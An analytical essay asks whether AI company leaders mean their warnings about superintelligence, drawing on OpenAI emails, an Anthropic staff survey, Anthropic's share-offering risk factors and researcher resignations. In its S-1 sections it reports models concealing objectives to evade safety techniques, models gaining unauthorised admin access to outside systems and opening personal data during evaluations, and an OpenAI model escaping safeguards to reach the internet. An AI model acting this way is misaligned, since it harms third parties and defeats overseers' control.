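On 27 October 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studied how to keep superintelligent machines from destroying humanity, discussed its strategy with three guests. They were Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford (MIRI, 2014). Karnofsky, who later married Amodei's sister Daniela, had called the meeting. In the transcript, he said that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about MIRI's plans and that they would tell one another, "That's a bad strategy" (MIRI, 2014).

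Amodei was already spending his free time on the safety of superintelligence, and he already disagreed with the best-known people worried about it over what to do. He had no company to promote then, so the meeting is better evidence of sincere concern than anything he has said since. It is poor evidence of when he expected superintelligence, because a person can attend a meeting about it without expecting it soon. The participants also knew that MIRI was recording them, and MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript before publishing it.

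His first well-known public statement on the subject was milder. In 2016, while at Google, he wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Steinhardt and four others. They argued that researchers could study AI accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which they thought led to speculative and imprecise discussions. A young scientist who wanted other scientists to take the subject seriously had good reason to sound calm. If his public and private views differed in those years, he was probably understating his fears, whereas the marketing theory would predict that he exaggerated them.

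### The OpenAI founders' emails

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. Both sides then released emails from the early years, OpenAI on its website and Musk's lawyers as court exhibits. Each side released what helped its case, so a reader can't conclude much from what is missing.

Altman began the correspondence in May 2015, when he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a laboratory whose mission would be to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

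These emails match Altman's public statements about danger. That February, he had called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence. But Musk was very rich and had compared AI research to "summoning the demon" the previous autumn, so writing to him about the danger of letting Google win was also a good way to get his support. We can't tell from the emails whether Altman would have written the same thing to someone who dismissed the danger.

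They do show an ambition that OpenAI left out of its first announcement, so here too the private version was bolder than the public one. In December 2015 the founders presented a research institution that would advance AI for everyone's benefit, and wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come. They did not mention Google or the aim of being first.

Private and public statements differ most clearly on money and openness. Shortly before the announcement, Musk advised the others to name a much bigger sum than $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested $1 billion, the figure used in the announcement, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk may have meant the pledge when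 he made it, but he chose the number partly for how it would sound.

The announcement also said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". Outsiders who took the name to mean that OpenAI would always publish its research had misunderstood the plan, and the founders did not correct them.

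By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars of computing, and they discussed turning OpenAI into a company. That September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. At the time, OpenAI's best-known achievement was a program that could beat professionals at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2.

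This is the strongest evidence in the emails that the founders believed in AGI. They risked the support of their richest backer in a dispute over who should control a machine that did not exist, and they had no outside audience to impress. People also fight over control of ordinary companies, and equity in this one might have been valuable without AGI, but the founders didn't need to mention dictatorship to argue about shares and votes.

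In the same message, Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" he wrote, adding that Altman's stated reasons had changed. Sutskever and Brockman had worked with Altman for almost two years and could question him in private, yet they could not tell whether he was sincere, so a reader who has only his public essays probably can't tell either.

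The negotiations failed. Altman told Musk's side that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Brockman was less sure in journal entries that the court unsealed before the trial. He asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and late in 2017 he wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the non-profit and became a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively and that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, so long as he controlled it.

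Brockman wrote his journal only for himself, so it is the best evidence of belief among these documents. It shows that he wanted to be rich and worried about deceiving a partner, but it doesn't show that he doubted AGI. Wanting to be rich is consistent with believing in AGI, because someone who expects it to be the most valuable invention in history has good reason to want a share of it.

Musk's account of his departure also changed with the audience. When he left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced that this would prevent a future conflict of interest, because his carmaker Tesla was doing more work on AI. Earlier that month he had told the others privately that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google and that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla. In December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google without dramatic changes at "0%. Not 1%," a forecast he seems to have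 sincerely believed but that proved badly wrong.

### What colleagues wrote about Altman

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker on two sets of internal documents about Altman. One was about 70 pages of memos and messages that Sutskever compiled for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. The other was more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei and others from Amodei's years at the company.

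Sutskever had already discussed his memo under oath, in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. In the memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm later reviewed the events and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Sutskever wrote the memo to persuade the directors to act, and he based much of it on what another executive, Mira Murati, had told him, so it is a case against Altman rather than a neutral record.

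Amodei's notes bear more directly on AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. According to The New Yorker, Amodei put this promise first on a list of demands when OpenAI was negotiating its first investment from Microsoft in 2019, then found that the contract gave Microsoft power to block a merger. He thought this gutted the Charter, though its public text did not change.

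The episode suggests that Amodei took the Charter's scenario literally. He was bargaining in private over a clause about what would happen when AGI was close, which a cynic would have traded away. It also suggests that OpenAI was willing to weaken a safety promise for $1 billion without telling the public. The account comes from a man who left to found a competitor, although he was still Altman's colleague when the events happened.

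These documents weaken the test in Altman's case. Comparing what a speaker tells different audiences works only if he is more candid with some than with others, and Altman's accusers say he told each person what suited the moment. If they are right, an email from him mostly shows what he thought the recipient wanted to hear.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Emails show the views of a handful of founders. The best source for the views of a whole workforce is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published on 16 October 2026. In it, 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly the same questions.

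*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean account, describes how the two polls were conducted. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned the public between 11 and 23 August, using an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its own staff between 9 and 12 August, with people from every department taking part, and did not weight their answers. Half the public respondents answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the employees answered about 2030.

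One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do already. They disagreed about the future:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
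| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | More than half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

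Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates by putting each person's answers about abilities, adoption, autonomy, time saved and re-employment into Anthropic's economic model, so the rates are not anybody's forecast. They could do this for 3,259 members of the public and 1,093 employees. An economy that kept growing at 17.1 percent would double in about four and a half years, and the United States has come near that rate only while mobilising for the Second World War. Even 5.4 percent is well above the post-war average of about 3 percent, so the public's answers also implied a boom. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap between the groups.

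Among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that employees and the public reason about jobs in much the same way but start from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

Those beliefs may come from experience. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. An employee working this way can easily picture AI doing three quarters of her job. But her job is largely reading and writing on a computer, so a programmer at Anthropic who answers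 75 percent and a nurse who answers 28 percent could both be right about their own work.

The survey makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders tell the public a story their employees don't believe, but it supports only versions of that story in which AI advances more slowly. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI better than people at essentially everything was perhaps two years away. An employee could expect a Nobel-level discovery in 2030 and still think that forecast far too early. The survey's five topics also leave out catastrophe, so the answers don't show how many employees share his fears of it.

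An employer's survey of its own staff has other weaknesses. Anthropic had more than 3,000 employees that month, so fewer than 45 percent of them answered. If sceptics were busier or saw no point in taking part, the figure for all staff could be well below 91 percent. Employees may also answer as they think a loyal colleague would, and many held shares that were about to go on sale. Anthropic published the results ten days before its share-offering document.

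The comparison group has problems too. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would lower the 39 percent figure to between 31 and 34 percent. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The public's answers seem fairly stable. According to Park, when Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, the implied growth rate was 5.6 percent, though the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44 percent.

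Reporters have learned more about the staff's fears than the survey did. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report from November based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, and some were debating whether to train new ones at all. The most worried employees have the most reason to talk to a reporter, so "many" could mean a vocal minority. Still, they were criticising their employers' products anonymously, so it's unlikely they were trying to advertise them.

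### Anthropic's share-offering document

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. The law restricts what a company may say about its shares outside this document. Anthropic, which is known for 19,000-word essays, announced the filing in three factual sentences followed by two paragraphs of legal notices (Anthropic, 2026).

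*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. In the best-known passage, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says this concern exists even "within our organization". Anthropic says the danger is greatest where people misuse or weaponize AI, or where systems act with a high degree of autonomy. Such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". An accident could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

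Other passages are more specific. Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports a disclosure that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

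Anthropic tells investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant flaws in the next model's training. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage on how errors might pass from one version of Claude to the next, "compounding across successive versions". The company also concedes that it may not notice "a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after it has occurred".

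The same process is also Anthropic's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company's central strategy is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors therefore learn both that this process might get out of control and that Anthropic depends on it.

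Amodei had spent the autumn publicly asking the industry to slow its pace, but Anthropic doesn't offer to slow down alone. Mowshowitz finds that letting outside evaluators work inside the company is the only part of that programme Anthropic will carry out by itself. The rest depends on other developers doing the same. This is consistent with Amodei's essays, in which he asked for rules that would bind everyone. Anthropic also concedes that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

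Anthropic's legal structure would make slowing down easier than at most companies. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Impatient shareholders could not easily force the founders to go faster, so any reluctance to slow down would have to come from the founders' own judgement of the competition.

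### Softer than the essays

The filing and Amodei's essays describe the same dangers but differ in tone and precision. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether our institutions were mature enough to use it. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. The corresponding passage of the filing gives no date and doesn't mention a swarm. It says that Anthropic's models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which might lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

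This anticlimax is partly a convention of risk factors, in which a company has to explain how an event would hurt investors. Even its description of a catastrophe therefore ends with damage to the business. Carpenter mocks the results as "comical understatements".

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, but the filing gives no probability and uses only the word "could". He was also softer on television. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI and posts as So8res (2026), describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to what the departed researcher Jacob Coxon had meant, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Few people would describe a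 one-in-ten chance of extinction that way. Soares is a critic who wants Anthropic to do far more to stop the race, but the exchange is on video.

Amodei's warnings have varied with the audience. They were strongest in long essays and interviews for people who follow AI, and more guarded with investors while Anthropic was asking them for more money than ever before. If he were exaggerating the danger to raise money, he should have been most alarming to investors.

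The founders' letter at the front of the filing is closer to the essays. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the hope that AI could cure diseases that have "plagued humanity for millennia", including cancer and Alzheimer's. He concludes that the company is offering investors something far more ambitious than software that helps scientists write code. Mowshowitz thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Both readings have some support in the filing, since the letter is about the mission and the risk factors use the language of a normal company.

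### Extreme or too mild?

The risk factors startled journalists. Mills called them the wildest in the history of share offerings and wrote that no modern company had gone to such existential extremes. When Reuters reported the planned warning in September, the blogger Reece (2026) responded with "Yawn", put the risk to humanity at zero and said he was tired of extreme rhetoric. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

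Mills compared the warnings with other companies' filings, which don't mention the end of humanity, while Mowshowitz compared them with what Anthropic's leaders had said elsewhere. The warnings can therefore be extreme for a prospectus even if they are mild by Amodei's standards. Only Mowshowitz's comparison helps us judge sincerity, because it compares what the same speaker tells different audiences.

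Some coverage also overstated the warning. Reuters reported it as being about "advanced AI", while ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported it as a statement that Anthropic's own products could pose an existential risk. Anthropic does discuss dangers from its own models, but a warning about what the whole field may build is a different admission from a warning about its own products.

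The length of the risk section is weak evidence of alarm. In a chart in Mills's article, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600. But the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines aren't expected to threaten civilisation. Most of Anthropic's section covers matters such as keeping staff, paying for computing capacity and its dispute with the Pentagon.

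SpaceX is a better comparison, because its filing also covers xAI, Musk's AI developer. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, though not all of them concern AI, since SpaceX also launches rockets. Musk was warning about extinction before Amodei ran a company. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to tell investors about risks on this scale, SpaceX either left Musk's best-known fear out of its filing or expressed it so mildly that reporters didn't count it. Musk may not hold the fear strongly, or his lawyers may have seen no need to mention it. Once OpenAI's filing is public, readers can make the same comparison for Altman. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on it, while Wilson Sonsini worked on Anthropic's.

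### What lawyers add and remove

A cautious lawyer lists every risk she can think of in a prospectus, so a warning there isn't necessarily more trustworthy than one in an essay. The State of AI, a news site, argues that for five years existential risk was "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss and helped set it apart from its rivals, whereas a prospectus is a representation made under legal liability. That liability comes from the Securities Act of 1933 and mostly punishes companies for saying too little about risk. Hardly anyone sues because a company warned of a disaster that never came. Warnings also protect a company in court, since it can argue that investors knew what might happen.

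Anthropic's lawyers also had reason to include extinction in the filing because the company's chief executive had been giving odds on it in public. If the filing had omitted the risk and a disaster had then driven down the share price, investors could have quoted him as proof that the company concealed what it believed. The warning is there partly because of his essays, so its agreement with them doesn't independently confirm that he meant what he wrote.

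Other considerations push lawyers to tone the language down. Their client wants to sell shares, and buyers may not want to own part of a company that calls itself a threat to humanity. A vivid admission could also be used against the company in a different lawsuit. Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models could cite it as evidence that the company had foreseen that harm. Lawyers balancing these opposing pressures tend to settle on impersonal sentences which say that advanced AI "could" pose risks, without attributing to anyone the belief that it will. The passive voice that Mowshowitz noticed may therefore reflect Wilson Sonsini's legal caution more than Amodei's beliefs.

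The specific disclosures are better evidence than the general ones. American courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. So Anthropic could hardly warn that its models might break into other organisations' systems without adding that four of them had. Readers can also check an incident that has a date and a victim, unlike a statement about humanity. The filing's cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy.

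Promises in a filing carry more legal risk than warnings. The Supreme Court held in its 2015 Omnicare decision that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it proves wrong, but that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold. In the passage Turner quotes, Anthropic's founders wrote that they expect AI to "profoundly accelerate" biological and medical progress. If internal messages showed that they didn't believe this, investors who had lost money would have grounds to sue.

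Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company had planned to sell them for between $70 and $78, according to *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026). It priced them at $83, in the largest share offering in history, and they began trading on 19 November.

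## Weighing what people give up for their stated beliefs

Anthropic's founders told investors that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and still sold them shares in a record offering. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned ten weeks before those shares began trading and left without any. An act like his is a costly signal, which is evidence of a belief because someone who didn't hold that belief would find the act too expensive.

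The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if she learned nothing useful earning it, as long as less able people would find it too hard to be worth the trouble. Likewise, a sacrifice is evidence of belief only if believers would make it and most other people wouldn't.

### How far a resignation should move a listener

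Suppose a listener thinks a researcher who talks about extinction is equally likely to fear it or to be only repeating what her colleagues say. Suppose also that 2 percent of researchers who sincerely fear it would resign in public and give up their shares in the company, and that 0.2 percent of those who don't would do the same for other reasons, such as exhaustion or a quarrel with a manager. With these made-up rates, a sincere worrier is ten times as likely to resign this way, so if the researcher does, the odds that she is sincere rise from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91 percent. A more suspicious listener who started at 1:4 would move to 10:4, or about 71 percent.

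The result depends on the ratio between the two rates. If resigning brings fame or a better job, more people who aren't worried will resign, which lowers the ratio. If 1 percent of them resign instead of 0.2 percent, the ratio falls to 2, and even odds move only to 2:1. So it matters where the person goes next. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he joined Anthropic within the month, so he probably gave up less than if he had left the industry.

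With the same rates, a listener learns almost nothing when someone stays. Of the sincere worriers, 98 percent would stay, as would 99.8 percent of the others, so a listener who began with a 50 percent chance that the person was sincere should lower it only to about 49.5 percent. A listener who thinks that 60 percent of sincere worriers would quit should lower it to about 29 percent. Much of the argument over whether AI companies' staff mean what they say is a disagreement about how many sincere worriers would quit, which nobody has measured.

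A resignation is evidence that the person who resigned was sincere. It reveals little about the executives who kept their jobs, and it doesn't make a forecast accurate. In 1844 some followers of the preacher William Miller made a large sacrifice by leaving their crops in the fields, because they sincerely but wrongly believed the world would end that October.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years on it, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

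Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was quitting the AI industry as well as his job. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. In posts quoted by the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, and that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

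Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon told Axios that he had left after four months and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had OpenAI shares, which would rise if his warning made AI companies in general look more valuable. But he had accused OpenAI by name and suggested a ban that would hurt its business, so those shares gave him a reason to keep quiet.

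Coxon's future pay may be the larger loss. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements offering entry-level staff around $400,000. But Coxon is young enough to go back, so nobody can yet say what his decision will cost him.

Critics soon questioned Coxon's expertise. According to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios it was four months, and Bremmer's figure also leaves out his years at OpenAI. Coxon did, however, train models rather than specialise in safety. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore a judgement about the race, which outsiders can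 also make. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secret about what the industry's leaders believe.

Other critics suspected a campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had clearly planned the publicity. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo and finds little support for claims about funding from safety advocates. Coxon could have planned the publicity and still been sincere, but attention is a benefit, so a large audience makes it slightly easier to explain his resignation by something other than fear of extinction. Benthall (2026) pointed out in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the warnings had returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares. That timing is a reason to suspect people who own the shares, but Coxon had just given up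 his shares.

The security researcher Nathan Hamiel dismissed the claim of imminent extinction as "absolutely preposterous". In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026), he wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes" of that factory. The insult implies that Coxon believes what he says. But Hamiel disputes the forecast, and Coxon's sacrifice doesn't show that the forecast is right.

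### Agreement from people who stayed

Coxon also claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation can't establish what his colleagues think, but some of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also work on safety at Anthropic, backed Coxon too, and that Benton called his account "broadly accurate".

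These three kept their jobs and their shares. But Hubinger told the public that his employer, Anthropic, had no plan for the danger it says it was founded to reduce, and he did so while the company was preparing to sell stock. An employee using fear as advertising would have said that Anthropic was the company with the plan.

Hubinger gave his odds of extinction for the next ten years, while Coxon warned about 2030. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) stresses that Coxon wrote "could". It also distinguishes predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 from predicting that companies will deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that everyone will die by then. Each of these predictions needs its own argument, however sincere the speaker is.

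On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In paddo's view this "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted the diagnosis and rejected the ban. The statement may have cost a little, since a share offering was approaching, but contradicting Coxon would also have been awkward after Amodei's own head of alignment research had endorsed him.

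### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After a public outcry in May, OpenAI dropped the threat, and he kept his shares.

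Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, but the signal depends on what he expected to lose when he refused. In one respect, his refusal is stronger evidence than what Coxon gave up. A researcher who was tired or had a better offer might also have resigned, but she would have signed the promise and kept the money. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up $1.7 million for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which is hard to explain unless he thought he had something important to say. Coxon gave up shares he didn't yet own, after a short time at the company, but unlike Kokotajlo, he did lose them.

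### A letter with 1,100 signatures

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

An employee risks little by signing a letter that her bosses have signed too. In June 2024, when Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published a letter demanding the right to warn the public, six left out their names, presumably because they expected to be punished. Two years later people could safely express the same worry, so the 2026 letter is useful mainly as a count of people willing to endorse a mild request. It did not commit the signers or their employers to stop anything. A slowdown might reduce the value of the signers' shares, but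 no single signature was likely to cause one.

### What pacing would cost Anthropic

Amodei took up the letter's phrase in two essays. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) four days after Coxon resigned. It says that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities, though this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

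Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. Besides proposing legislation, he listed things Anthropic was already doing alone, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes in detail. Most of the measures in the two essays would cost Anthropic something, but a company with no fear of catastrophe might accept many of them:

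| Measure | Cost to Anthropic | Why an unworried company might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Some secrecy, and perhaps embarrassing reports | They reassure customers and regulators |
| Limits agreed with other companies | Speed | Rivals slow down too |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing until governments agree | It can propose this for free |
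| Delaying the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks | Part of any lead over rivals | It protects the model from thieves |
| Holding back general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Sales from late launches | Misuse leads to lawsuits |
| Moving more than 100 staff, including senior ones, to safety and security | Slower work on capabilities | Reliable products sell better |
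| Waiting 14 days before using a frontier model to help improve later ones | Two weeks of help per model | The wait is short, and the company can end it |

Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes sense in an agreement that rivals have to accept, but it also makes his proposal weak evidence of what he believes. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but that his fear comes second to commercial ambition, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that the evaluators will restrain Anthropic much. He writes that they lack the state backing that bank supervisors have, and that they sit among much better-paid Anthropic staff and will eventually apply for jobs there.

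The six-week delay is more informative because Anthropic's rivals don't have to match it. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead. But the chips it isn't using for pretraining can serve paying customers, and outsiders can't tell when training would otherwise have begun. The evaluators could check this if Anthropic let them publish the answer. The announcement also came 11 days after trading began, too late to affect the price Anthropic got for its shares.

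OpenAI had also postponed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A company that cared only about its reputation might do the same after a breach. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. If that is true, Anthropic's delay is a better sign of concern than OpenAI's.

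The 14-day wait is a rough measure of how much delay Anthropic will accept alone, since Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on everyone. In its prospectus, the company likewise leaves most of a slowdown to collective action. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Its largest known sacrifice was the government contracts it lost in February 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. That shows it will give up business for some of its principles, but it isn't direct evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

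### Spending on computers

Technology companies' spending on computing can also look like a costly signal, since nobody commits hundreds of billions of dollars to something they think is worthless. But it is unclear which belief the spending supports.

Suppose that 90 percent of boards expecting AGI within a few years would approve such spending, as would 70 percent of those expecting only fast-growing demand for today's kind of AI and 5 percent of those expecting demand to level off. The spending would then be 14 times as likely from a board that expects only fast growth as from one that expects demand to level off, which would make it strong evidence of belief in growth. But it would be only about 1.3 times as likely from a board that expects AGI as from one that expects only fast growth. If a reader had thought the two equally likely, the spending would raise the probability that the board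 expects AGI from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

The rates for AGI and ordinary growth are close because the same chips can serve both. A data centre built to train a superhuman AI scientist can also run models that answer customers' questions and write their software. The money mostly belongs to shareholders and lenders, so an executive who approves the spending gives up little of her own.

A bet that pays off only if AGI arrives would be better evidence. Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, raised about $3 billion in its first year. It had no product and planned to sell none until it had built superintelligence. Investing in it was much closer to that kind of bet, though some investors may just have hoped to sell their stakes to someone more optimistic.

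### Why not stop?

If engineers thought a bridge had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone who crossed it, they wouldn't open it. People who give similar odds for AI and keep building it seem either to disbelieve those odds or to be reckless. Moving staff or delaying models doesn't fully answer this objection, because those sacrifices are tiny compared with the harm they describe.

The companies reply that stopping alone wouldn't remove the danger. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one developer would only change who led the field, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", Quartz reported. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Amodei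 adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Not all rivals had slowed down. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

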